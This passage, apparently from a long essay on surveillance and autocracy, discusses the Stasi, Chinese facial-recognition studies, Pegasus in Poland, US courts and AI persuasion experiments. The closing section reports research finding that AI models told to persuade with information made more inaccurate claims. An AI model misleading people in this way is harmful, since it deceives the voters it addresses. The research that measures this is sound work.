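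The Stasi knew the activists well, but most of the people who marched in the autumn of 1989 had never joined an opposition group. Its informers could make a small circle of friends distrust one another, but they could do little about the 70,000 strangers who marched in Leipzig on 9 October. Arresting every known activist would not have ended the shortages or the travel restrictions.

The conditions that had kept people quiet were also disappearing. Hungary opened its border with Austria in September, so East Germans could leave again, and the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev showed no sign of sending troops to save their government. The Stasi could report all this to the party leaders but could not make them agree on a response. Mielke left office on 7 November, two days before the Wall opened. His staff tried to destroy millions of documents, but many survived, including some already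 shredded and packed into sacks, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi*.

### Harm that outlasted the state

Informers also did damage that lasted long after East Germany ended. This damage is hard to measure because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already poor or distrustful. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, got around this problem by comparing counties on either side of the borders between East Germany's administrative districts. The Stasi's district offices decided how closely to watch their territory, while almost all other policy came from the central government. Two neighbouring counties could therefore have similar histories and economies but very different numbers of informers.

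The paper compares counties whose density of informers differed by one standard deviation, which was more than a third of the average density. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties earned 84 euros a month less and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They trusted strangers less, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and were less interested in politics, less likely to say they would vote and less likely to be self-employed. The loss of trust appeared before the economic harm, and Lichter and colleagues trace much of that harm to lower levels of education. The journal version, published in 2021, reports the same pattern.

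A tenth of a standard deviation is a small change for any one person. But the study compares heavily watched places with less heavily watched ones, so it can't measure how much harm the whole system did. Its findings on trust and politics also matter for constitutions because, in Weingast's model, citizens protect their rights by defending one another, and people who distrust strangers and ignore politics are less likely to do that. The Stasi seems to have left this defence weaker for years after the dictatorship ended.

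### Facial recognition and protest in China

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that modern dictatorships seldom copy the Stasi's mass use of informers because it damages trust and economic growth and requires a large bureaucracy that may itself threaten the ruler. Digital surveillance doesn't rely on people informing on their friends, needs fewer staff, and is easier to hide.

The most direct evidence that surveillance reduces protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with local security agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, purchases there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The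 agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. Police departments that bought the software later hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

Police buy facial recognition software where they already have trouble, so simply counting protests after a purchase would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather conditions, such as thunder, rain and visibility, which affect whether unrest breaks out in a particular city when it is breaking out elsewhere in China. If the software works, a city that has bought much more of it for its police should have fewer incidents than another city with equally favourable weather for unrest.

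They found that each additional standard deviation of security AI an area had accumulated cut the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter. Where agencies had accumulated cameras as well, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, also made no detectable difference, which makes it less likely that the result reflects richer or better-run local governments.

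The evidence is good but not conclusive. Unlike the weather, the decision to buy AI is not random, and the simplest version of the estimate is only weakly statistically significant. News reports of unrest also don't measure discontent, since people who stay at home because a camera might recognise them may be as angry as before. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

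They also found that firms which won security contracts after unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years, including products for ordinary commercial customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The Stasi's informers left their counties poorer, whereas China's spending on facial recognition seems to have helped a growing industry. If so, a ruler may no longer have to choose between surveillance and economic growth.

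### Arrests in place of welfare

Xu examines what a government does with better information about its citizens. In his theory, radicals would organise a protest and moderates might join one. A ruler who can't tell them apart spends money on everyone, which keeps the moderates from joining a protest. A ruler who can identify the radicals may find it cheaper to arrest them.

Suppose a county has 1,000 discontented people, ten of whom are radicals. Keeping them all content through welfare costs 1 per person, or 1,000 in total, while investigating a suspect costs 20. If only one suspect in ten is a radical, the police need about 100 investigations to find all ten, which cost 2,000, so welfare is cheaper. If better data mean that half of suspects are radicals, the police need only 20 investigations, which cost 400. The government can then save money by cutting welfare and making arrests.

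To test this, Xu studied the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that reached different parts of China at different times. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. If someone on a watchlist bought a ticket to Beijing to present a petition, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street camera networks in about 660 pilot counties, in waves completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012.

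Xu compared how spending and arrests changed in counties with and without a finished system. His main estimate is that the first phase increased local spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 11.6 per cent, though a more cautious method gives 3.6 per cent. After the camera phase, pilot counties detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties. The average was only 0.13, so this nearly doubled the number.

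Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance. The shortfall across welfare, education and agriculture was about 60 per cent larger than the increase in security spending, so that increase alone cannot explain it. Xu takes this as support for his theory, but he cannot rule out that officials used the information to direct benefits to particular people.

The prisoner records are incomplete, and local security budgets also pay for ordinary policing. Still, the two studies together indicate that surveillance helped local governments prevent unrest and punish organisers, at least for some years. By 2017 the difference in arrests between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of known dissidents to arrest, or that people had learned to hide.

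The welfare finding matters even if surveillance doesn't lengthen a ruler's time in office. A dictator who fears the public but doesn't know whom to arrest has a reason to build clinics. This fear is a cruder restraint than a court, but it helps people whom no court protects. Xu's evidence suggests that surveillance weakens this restraint. He also expects rulers who stop protests early to rely less on the army, which would make a military takeover less likely.

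### The calibration dilemma

Software that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a threat. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that every autocrat faces a "calibration dilemma" in setting this threshold, and they believe better AI cannot remove it. A low threshold flags many innocent people, who may become angry, while a high one misses more real opponents.

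They argue partly from arithmetic. Suppose a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and correctly classifies 99 per cent of the threats and 99 per cent of everyone else. It will probably catch all ten threats, but it will also flag 1 per cent of the 999,990 innocent people, which is about 10,000. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is therefore a real threat. The police can either ignore the list and waste their money, or investigate thousands of innocent people.

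Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this. That is too strong as a claim about arithmetic, because a government can check the flagged people again using different evidence. Suppose it scans everyone's movements, then reads the messages of those it has flagged, then examines the bank records of those still on the list. If each check is 99 per cent accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the others, the second check cuts the number of innocent people flagged from 10,000 to about 100, and the third cuts it to about one. Together, the checks still catch about 97 per cent of the real threats.

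The result depends on the checks making independent mistakes. Some innocent people look suspicious however you examine them. For example, a dissident's sister might visit his flat, send him messages and lend him money. The last column of the table assumes that 1,000 of the 10,000 innocent people first flagged are like her, and that every check flags them.

| Number of checks | Real threats still flagged, out of 10 | Innocent people flagged if mistakes are independent | Innocent people flagged if 1,000 always look suspicious |
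|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 1,090 |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 1,001 |

Additional checks soon stop helping in the last column, much as extra constitutional checks add little when one cause can disable them all. A better model might learn to distinguish the sister from the dissident, but it would need reliable examples of both. Police who routinely arrest dissidents' relatives will arrest the sister too and record the model's flagging of her as correct.

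A ruler might also tolerate 10,000 false positives. The Stasi had about 5,700 full-time employees for every million people, so each would have had fewer than two flagged people to investigate. Police with AI that could read and summarize files would need far fewer staff. How angry the innocent become also depends on what the police do to them. People wrongly imprisoned for a year will remember it, and so will their families. If the police instead stopped them from buying train tickets during a party congress, they might never learn why.

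### How people adapt

The way people adapt to surveillance is a better argument for the dilemma than arithmetic. Software learns from past behaviour, and people change what they do when they know the police are using such software. They invent slang, leave their phones at home or meet in person. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention the masks, umbrellas and laser pointers that Hong Kong protesters used against cameras. Real opponents have more reason than anyone to learn these tricks. If five of the ten threats in a million people leave their phones at home, every check that relies on phone data will miss the same five.

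Surveillance can protect a ruler even from opponents it fails to find, because hiding makes it harder to organise. An activist who gives up his phone to avoid the police also loses the easiest way to reach thousands of people he has never met.

Some surveillance tasks are also much easier than prediction. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify a known person in a controlled setting. In 2019 the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had already protested alone, so the police did not have to predict anything. If people expect the police to recognise them afterwards, fewer of them will join the next protest, even if the software can't predict who will take part.

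The belief that a surveillance system sees everything can be as useful to a ruler as the system itself. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely because they regulate themselves and watch one another. But the effect weakens as people get used to the cameras and reconsider the risk of breaking a rule. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the exaggerated belief in the system's powers a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. They expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes.

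### Health codes and street cameras

During the pandemic, Chinese authorities gave people a green, yellow or red code on their phones. A red code could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home, and some people received one without a clear explanation or a practical way to appeal. In 2022, when customers of rural banks in Henan province tried to travel to protest over their frozen savings, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them.

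In November of that year, protests against pandemic controls broke out in several cities. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no text to delete. On 7 December, the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the controls, but it also detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such a swing from strict control to sudden relaxation "threshold whiplash".

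The health codes are an imperfect example of the calibration dilemma. If the reports from Henan are right, officials deliberately used the system against bank customers rather than mistaking them for sick people, and it apparently worked. Many of the November protesters were angry about the lockdowns themselves, which would have confined them even if every code had been accurate. The episode does show that a control imposed on everyone can give millions of people the same grievance at once. A police force skilled at picking out individuals has trouble when so many people share a grievance, as the Stasi did. In China, though, the protesters changed a policy and the Communist Party stayed in power.

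Iran used cameras more directly against dissent. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-equipped street cameras to identify women who broke the hijab law, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people in all 31 provinces joined what Anastasopoulos and Lian describe as the largest protests since 1979. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that more than 30,000 people may have died, but the toll is disputed.

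Even with the cameras, Iran's rulers had to find men willing to shoot protesters. That is a serious failure for a technology that is supposed to stop protests before they start. But we don't know how many smaller protests the cameras discouraged, or how much they later helped the police find people who had taken part. A ruler with machines that would fire on a crowd would also have much less need to predict protests.

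### What frightened people hide

A ruler who punishes criticism soon stops hearing it, because people publicly express views that differ from their private ones. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. In East Germany's local elections of May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall opened, the official count gave the ruling party's list 98.85 per cent of the vote. The count was fraudulent, but many people really had voted for candidates they did not want.

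An example shows why this can surprise everyone, including the people involved. In a workshop of ten workers, one will protest whatever the others do. The second and third will each join once two people are protesting, the fourth once three are, and so on up to the tenth, who will join once nine are. Only the first worker protests, and the other nine look loyal. Suppose the second worker then becomes slightly angrier and is willing to join a single protester. That makes two protesters, which brings in the third worker, then the fourth, until all ten are protesting.

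On the day before, a system that tracked only what people did would have recorded one protester and nine loyal workers. Even a system that could read the second worker's mind would have detected only a slight change in his mood. To foresee the protest, the ruler would need to know what each worker would do in a situation that had not yet arisen, which the workers may not know themselves. Better AI might not help much with this, since the missing information may not be in the data.

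Local officials make the problem worse because they have a reason to leave incidents out of their reports when their superiors demand stability, and to exaggerate them when their superiors demand vigilance. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that software trained on these reports makes the same distortions look precise. A ruler who might be suspicious of a governor's optimistic letter may not question a risk score with two decimal places.

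Xu, by contrast, argues that digital surveillance solves the ruler's information problem. The disagreement is partly about what the ruler wants to know. Xu focuses on identifying radicals, and his prisoner data suggest that surveillance helps with that. Anastasopoulos and Lian focus more on how widespread discontent is and how quickly it could spread. A ruler can learn much more about his active opponents while remaining badly wrong about everyone else. If he also follows Xu's logic and spends less on welfare, he may create new discontent that he can't see.

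Future AI systems might reveal more about private opinions than the Stasi could learn. People tell chatbots about their debts, marriages and fears, and some would probably say things about the government that they would not say to a neighbour. A ruler who could secretly read those conversations would have a better measure of public opinion than any dictator before him. But he would have to keep his access secret, because if he arrested people for what they had typed, others would soon start lying to their chatbots too.

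### Could closed systems become the stable ones?

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks AI may eventually favour closed political systems over open ones. His essay in the Nepali Times starts from a curve he drew two decades ago to relate a country's openness to its stability. Consolidated autocracies are fairly stable because they are closed, and mature democracies are even more stable because they are open. Countries in between are the most likely to break down, so the curve is shaped like a J.

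Bremmer argues that technology changes the shape of this curve. The early internet favoured open systems because it helped citizens communicate. Later technology concentrated data among governments and large companies, which could use it to influence what people see and believe. He expects AI at first to make both very closed and very open societies more fragile. As control over the best models becomes more concentrated, he thinks the curve could reverse, leaving closed systems more stable than open ones. He thinks this can be avoided only if decentralised, open-source AI wins. His example is a public model that Taiwanese engineers and activists are building on top of DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

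This is a forecast, and the essay offers little evidence for it. The Chinese studies support part of it, since they found that surveillance reduced unrest and made arrests easier. But for the curve to reverse as Bremmer predicts, AI must also make democracies less stable, and the studies do not show that it does. In Mauritius, voters removed a government that had been caught wiretapping, which is a small piece of evidence against his forecast.

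Bremmer disagrees with Anastasopoulos and Lian about whether a government can find its own mistakes without letting people complain. Bremmer expects AI to know us better than we know ourselves, in which case a ruler could learn what was going wrong without a free press or honest elections. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that the noise and conflict of a democracy provide information that a ruler loses by suppressing them. China's experience in the pandemic counts against Bremmer on this point. Its government had as much data about its people as any other, yet it kept its lockdowns for nearly three years, until crowds protested in the streets.

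## What courts can do and what they depend on

In a country with independent courts, one person with a good case can sometimes achieve what it took crowds to achieve in China. But a court can check surveillance only if five conditions hold. Someone must find out about the abuse. A person it harmed must have standing, which is the legal right to sue over it. That person must have evidence, and the leader must not control the judges. Finally, the government must obey the ruling.

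A case fails if any step fails. If each of the five steps succeeded 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of abuses would end in a ruling that the government obeyed (0.8^5). If secrecy cut the chance of discovery to 20 per cent, the figure would fall to about 8 per cent, even with good judges. In practice the steps are linked, which can help the plaintiff. A single leaked document may reveal the abuse, show whom it harmed and serve as evidence in court.

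### Finding out

Targets of covert surveillance rarely notice anything they could complain about. FirstMile, a tool from the Israeli company Cognyte, let an operator locate a phone through the mobile network by typing in its number, without the owner noticing. Brazil's intelligence agency, ABIN, bought it at the end of 2018 and used it under President Jair Bolsonaro without asking a judge. The public learned of this only when the newspaper *O Globo* reported it in March 2023, after Bolsonaro had left office.

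Federal police concluded that a group inside ABIN had used FirstMile and other methods to follow politicians, journalists and four Supreme Court judges. In June 2025 they formally accused more than 30 people, including Bolsonaro's son Carlos. The main convictions came in a wider case about a plot to keep Bolsonaro in power after he lost the 2022 election. In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months and Alexandre Ramagem, his former ABIN director, to 16 years. Ramagem left for the United States around the time of the verdict. Both men deny wrongdoing. A month after the verdict, the court convicted two more men who had worked at ABIN.

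Alexandre de Moraes, the judge in charge of the case, was among the reported targets of the spying, and Bolsonaro's supporters call this proof of bias. Their objection has some merit, although Luiz Fux, another reported target, voted to acquit Bolsonaro. If a leader spies on every member of a supreme court, any of its judges who tries him will also be one of his victims.

Judges sometimes discover an abuse that the public does not know about. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret to review a programme that collects foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The programme also picks up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search for those messages. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that, in a ruling on 17 March 2026, the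 court found that the FBI's search filters let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and written reasons that the law has required since 2024. The court ordered the FBI to rebuild the filters but authorised another year of collection.

Eight days later, the government reported in a fact sheet that the FBI had a 98.9 per cent compliance rate in its searches for Americans. The law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but it had released neither by late October. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct.

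The court had to decide whether narrowing a list of results to one American's messages counts as a search for that person. AI could make such questions much harder. If an analyst asks a model to summarise anything suspicious, the model may process thousands of Americans' messages without anyone typing in a name.

### The right to sue

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged the law behind the same programme. They regularly spoke to people abroad whom the government might well want to monitor, and some travelled to meet them in person to avoid using the phone. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they had no standing. The information they needed was secret, so they could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages or that interception was "certainly impending". The Court also refused to treat the money they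 had spent on avoiding surveillance as an injury.

Four months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked an order that made the phone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could show that the government had collected its records. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that the group had standing and ruled that the collection programme went beyond what the law allowed.

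AI could make standing easier or harder to establish. If everyone knows that a system scans the whole population, anyone can show that it covers them. But if software reads everyone's messages and passes only a few to officials, the government could argue that it has not injured the rest. The people whose messages officials received might never find out.

### What Polish judges did not know

Polish law required the security services to get a court's approval before they tapped a phone. But judges approved surveillance requests without being told that the services would use Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, so they allowed something far more intrusive than they realised. An ordinary phone tap captures calls from the day it starts. Pegasus takes over the phone, so it can also copy years of stored messages and turn on the microphone.

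One Pegasus target was Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the opposition's campaign in the 2019 parliamentary election. His wife told a parliamentary commission that the authorities had taken 85,000 messages from him and manipulated private data for a smear campaign, according to the OECD's *Pegasus AI Spyware Used for Political Surveillance and Defamation in Poland* (2024). The Law and Justice government denied using Pegasus for political ends. When a European Parliament delegation came to investigate in September 2022, the interior ministry, the justice ministry and the anti-corruption bureau declined to meet it.

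After Law and Justice lost power in 2023, the new parliament opened an inquiry into the previous government's use of spyware. The Record's *Court in Poland blocks inquiry into previous government's spyware abuses* reported that three Constitutional Tribunal judges whom the party had appointed ruled against the inquiry, but the commission kept working. In January 2026 it announced that it would report the former heads of two security agencies to prosecutors, and in February prosecutors charged former security chiefs over Pegasus spyware.

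The charges were fairly narrow. Briefly's *Poland charges ex-intel chiefs for using Israel's Pegasus spyware* quotes prosecutors as saying that the men used the software without the required IT security accreditation and put secret information at risk. One of them, Maciej Materka, replied that courts had approved every operation, according to Arya News Agency. A judge's uninformed approval can thus do more harm than no judge at all, because it gives officials a defence later. The former justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, faces up to 25 years in prison on charges that include buying Pegasus with money meant for crime victims.

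Poland's surveillance law remains weak. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that the law did not require the authorities to tell people about past surveillance, even when telling them could do no harm, and gave them no effective remedy. UODO, Poland's data protection office, said in 2026 that a draft law meant to fix this still fell short.

An agency could mislead a judge about its use of AI in the same way. It might ask permission to analyse phone records it already holds without mentioning that its software will infer who belongs to which political group. The judge would have to know what the system can infer, as well as what data it receives, to understand what she was approving.

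### Opaque systems behind official secrecy

Under the presumption of regularity, American judges traditionally assume that officials acted properly and gave their real reasons unless there is clear evidence otherwise. *When Government Gets it Right* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2025) explains that courts therefore don't let plaintiffs demand internal documents just to test whether the stated reasons are true.

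Judges are losing that trust in the government. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2026) lists 90 cases since January 2025 in which judges distrusted what the administration told them, excluding a wave of immigration detention cases. But even a distrustful judge depends on the government to produce its records. IBTimes UK's *Judge Sets 9 December Deadline for Trump Admin* (2026) describes a lawsuit over documents about migrants held at Guantánamo Bay. The judge found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had failed to comply with four orders to explain its delays. The Coast Guard had spent more than 14 months on five pages.

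Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls AI in national security a "double black box". The inner box is the AI, whose designers can't fully explain how it reaches its results. The outer box is official secrecy, including the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court. Rozenshtein argues that judges can't review what they can't obtain or evaluate.

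Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle for courts than the difficulty of understanding how an AI system works. A judge doesn't have to understand a neural network to ask whose messages it read and whether anyone had a warrant. The system's inner workings matter more when legality depends on motive, for example when a protester claims that the system flagged her for her politics. Even then, an expert could rerun the system without her political posts and see whether her score changed, a test that nobody can perform on a human official. But the expert would need the model, data and settings used that day, and the government could classify all of them.

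Courts have sometimes accepted claims of secrecy too easily. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold a report on a fatal plane crash without reading it. Decades later, after the Air Force had declassified the report, the victims' families found that it described poor maintenance and contained few, if any, military secrets.

### Spying on judges in Colombia

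Montesinos bribed Peruvian judges, but a leader can also try to control judges by watching them. In Colombia, an intelligence agency called the DAS reported directly to Álvaro Uribe, who was president from 2002 to 2010. The Supreme Court was investigating members of Congress, many of them Uribe's allies, for ties to right-wing paramilitaries. DAS agents tapped judges' phones, recruited people who worked at the court, and secretly recorded the judges' deliberations. The magazine *Semana* exposed the spying in February 2009.

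A year later a separate body, the Constitutional Court, blocked a referendum on letting Uribe run for a third term. In 2005 it had allowed him to seek a second. The judges voted seven to two against the referendum, citing illegal campaign funding, procedural violations in Congress and the damage a third term would do to the constitution's balance of power. Uribe accepted the decision and left office that August.

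Colombia abolished the DAS in 2011. In 2015 the Supreme Court sentenced María del Pilar Hurtado, a former DAS director, to 14 years in prison and Bernardo Moreno, Uribe's former chief of staff, to eight years. Uribe denies ordering the spying, and no court has convicted him of it.

The way Colombia chooses its constitutional judges may have helped. They serve a single eight-year term, so they can't hope for reappointment, and the Senate elects them from lists from the president and two other high courts. *Semana*'s report may also have made it riskier to pressure judges. Still, this was one decision, and Versteeg and colleagues found that courts more often approve attempts to escape term limits.

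The DAS, Colombia's former intelligence agency, needed people to recruit informers, plant recorders and listen to the recordings. Some of these people later testified against their superiors. Software that transcribed every judge's calls would leave fewer potential witnesses.

### How much existing law permits

Even independent judges may find that a leader has broken no law. Rozenshtein argues that most of what AI would let a president do is allowed under current American constitutional law. Federal employees, for instance, have little right to privacy in their work messages, so the Constitution lets the government read most of them.

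He also describes what he calls perfect enforcement. Congress wrote thousands of criminal laws assuming that prosecutors would ignore most minor violations. If software detected every violation, a president could punish them all and claim he was only doing his duty to execute the law. Treating every offender alike might even satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

A leader who wants to silence opponents would want to search everyone's records but prosecute only his critics. American law forbids punishing people for protected speech, and judges have often enforced that rule. According to The National Memo's *Trump Is Waging An 'Astonishingly Broad' War On Free Speech*, Reuters counted 75 rulings against the second Trump administration in 93 free-speech cases. Four law firms challenged executive orders that punished them for their clients and causes, and all four won. In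 those cases the president had put his grievances in writing, whereas a tax audit that began with a secret risk score would be much harder to challenge.

Emergencies give presidents still more freedom. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court has usually deferred to presidents who invoke national security, from Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports to the internment of Japanese Americans. He counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force. In the past, deference did limited damage because wars and crises ended. Rozenshtein fears that a constant threat of AI-enabled attacks could justify permanent emergency powers, and that the president's own AI systems might determine what counts as a threat.

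The exceptions matter more than Rozenshtein's argument suggests. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and Truman returned them. In 1972 the Court unanimously rejected the Nixon administration's claim that it could wiretap domestic groups without a warrant to protect national security. In October 2025 Rozenshtein cited Trump's emergency tariffs as an example of presidential power, and the Court struck them down four months later. But Head Topics' *Trump administration uses legal jujitsu to outmaneuver courts and win policy goals* reports that Trump used other laws to reimpose tariffs on about 60 countries.

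*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) bears most directly on AI. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. Older cases suggested that people lose their privacy rights in records they share with a company, but the Court required a warrant, by five votes to four, partly because phone tracking is much cheaper and easier than older methods. By that reasoning, removing a practical limit on surveillance can lead courts to impose a legal one, which is the opposite of what Rozenshtein expects.

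The Court called its decision narrow, though, and said it was not considering national security. Cases about a new tool take years to reach the Court. Bondank-Harmon (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance*, imagines agents following a peaceful protester through number-plate cameras that also read her bumper stickers.

### Whether the government obeys

Courts command no soldiers or police. Even the US marshals, who enforce federal court orders, work for the Justice Department. A judge can fine or jail people for contempt of court, but usually relies on officials to obey.

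*Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) describes an Associated Press review of the second Trump administration's first 15 months. Judges found that the administration had violated court orders in at least 31 lawsuits over policies such as mass layoffs, spending cuts and deportations. That is about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations during the full term of any other recent president.

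Immigration detention accounts for many more. A habeas corpus petition asks a judge to make the government justify holding someone. The Just Security study, which updated its totals in June 2026, gives the broadest count:

| Source | Cases covered | Non-compliance found |
|---|---|---|
| Thanawala | Policy lawsuits, first 15 months | At least 31 lawsuits |
| Just Security | Court cases other than the recent immigration habeas cases | 34 cases |
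| Just Security | Immigration habeas cases | At least 740 cases |

These are running totals, so they had probably risen by the time Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley published the study's fifth edition in October 2026.

The 740 cases are a small fraction of the immigration habeas petitions filed since January 2025, which number more than 97,000 according to Vladeck's *266. The Attorney General Jumps the Shark (Again)*. But many petitions never lead to an order, and nobody has checked every case. When a New Jersey judge made the government review its own record, it reported more than 50 violations across 547 cases, or almost one for every ten. These included 17 transfers out of the state against a judge's order and a deportation to Peru, according to Davis Vanguard's *Federal Judges Confront DOJ's Growing Noncompliance Amid Mass Deportation Push* (2026). The outside counts therefore probably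 miss many violations.

AI has made this kind of checking easier. Pompilio's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* explains how the legal publication Lawfare used Anthropic's Claude to write programs that searched federal court records for likely violations. Human analysts reviewed each case before adding it to the database.

The government's responses vary. In New Jersey, it expressed regret and called the violations unintentional. Elsewhere, a Justice Department spokesperson blamed "rogue judges" for the caseload, according to The Daily Beast's *Fuming Judges Deploy Nuclear Tactic to Fight Trump Admin*. The White House told the Associated Press that it would "continue to comply with lawful court rulings" and that higher courts had overturned unlawful ones.

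The White House is right that it often wins on appeal. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, higher courts allowed the underlying policy, limited what the judge could do about the violation, or both. But winning later doesn't excuse disobeying an order earlier, because an order normally binds the government until a court suspends or overturns it. Promising to obey only "lawful" rulings also lets the government decide which ones qualify. Even so, the administration backed down in about a third of those lawsuits, and in seven out of eight cases where courts blocked its actions, the review found no violation.

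A government can also obey each order but continue the practice that the court ruled against. By February 2026 courts had ruled more than 4,400 times that ICE had jailed people illegally, yet The Star's *Courts have ruled 4,400 times that ICE jailed people illegally* (2026) reported that the detentions continued. Each ruling typically freed one person. Or a government can finish a project before a court rules on it. The US government demolished the East Wing of the White House in three days, then kept 250 workers building the new ballroom 20 hours a day while the lawsuits proceeded. AI that could choose targets and prepare paperwork in minutes would give a government many more chances to act before courts can stop it.

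Punishment is slow as well. In September 2026, appeal judges were still considering how far a contempt inquiry into the March 2025 deportation flights to El Salvador could go. Threatening a named official can work much faster. In January 2026, a Minnesota judge ordered Todd Lyons, the acting head of ICE, to appear in person after the agency failed to give a detainee a bond hearing or release him. The judge offered to cancel the hearing if ICE released the man, and he did so after the agency complied. His order cancelling it, *Tobay Robles v. Noem Supplemental Order* (2026), includes a list of 96 orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases. The threat worked because Lyons could be held personally responsible. If software made detention decisions on the president's behalf, a judge would first have to work out whom to summon.

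## Elections under surveillance and mass persuasion

Voters can remove a leader whom the courts have failed to restrain. They don't need legal standing or evidence, and in Fearon's account the election result shows everyone at once how many people want the leader gone. But the leader still runs the government during the campaign, so he may be able to use its surveillance and persuasion tools to win votes or stop his opponents from winning them.

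### How an incumbent can turn surveillance into votes

Spying on rivals is the best documented method. An incumbent who reads the opposition's messages can learn its plans, find embarrassing material and identify members who might change sides. Montesinos paid opposition members of Peru's Congress to inform on their colleagues. In Poland, the man who ran the opposition's 2019 campaign was a target of Pegasus spyware, and the governing party, Law and Justice, won that election. These cases show that incumbents spy, but not how many votes it gains them. Governments that spy on rivals often also have friendly broadcasters and public money to spend, so the effect of the spying is hard to separate from the effect of those advantages.

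A government can also target voters using tax, benefit and immigration records that no campaign has. It might tailor messages to particular people or challenge their right to vote. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Trump administration sent election officials lists of alleged noncitizens on the voter rolls. A federal judge ordered it to stop, according to The Korea Times' *US Election Day arrives after surge in early voting* (2026). If a government wrongly flagged one citizen in a thousand, its list for a state with 10 million voters would include 10,000 citizens. Removing them from the rolls could decide a close race without changing anyone's opinion.

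The evidence on flooding the news with government messages is more mixed. Montesinos had a great deal of inside information, and his large payments to Peru's television channels suggest that he thought coverage mattered. AI makes text easy to produce, but people still have to read it, and they may learn to ignore a source that sends too much.

Intimidation can be efficient because a campaign depends on a few people who recruit the rest. If an organiser who would have found 50 volunteers gives up, and each volunteer would have spoken to 100 voters, the campaign loses 5,000 conversations. Chinese research on facial recognition suggests that surveillance can discourage protest. The effect on campaigning may be smaller in most countries with competitive elections, because campaigning there is legal and much safer than protesting in China.

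### What the persuasion experiments found

Researchers have measured AI persuasion far more precisely than any of these methods. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published later that year. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and which of eight strategies to use. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

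On average, the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's position. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. These are points on a scale of agreement, so a shift of 9.4 doesn't mean 9.4 per cent of people changed sides.

Models given a participant's existing views, and in some versions their age, ideology and party, were only 0.43 points more persuasive than models without this information. This counts against the fear that a government with a file on every citizen could write irresistible propaganda. But the researchers had only a few survey answers about each person, and a security service with years of private messages might do better.

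Facts and evidence, or what looked like them, worked better. Models told to concentrate on information were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could, but they were also less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 per cent of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. This advantage in persuasion may not hold for every model, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such instructions made some models more persuasive and others less.

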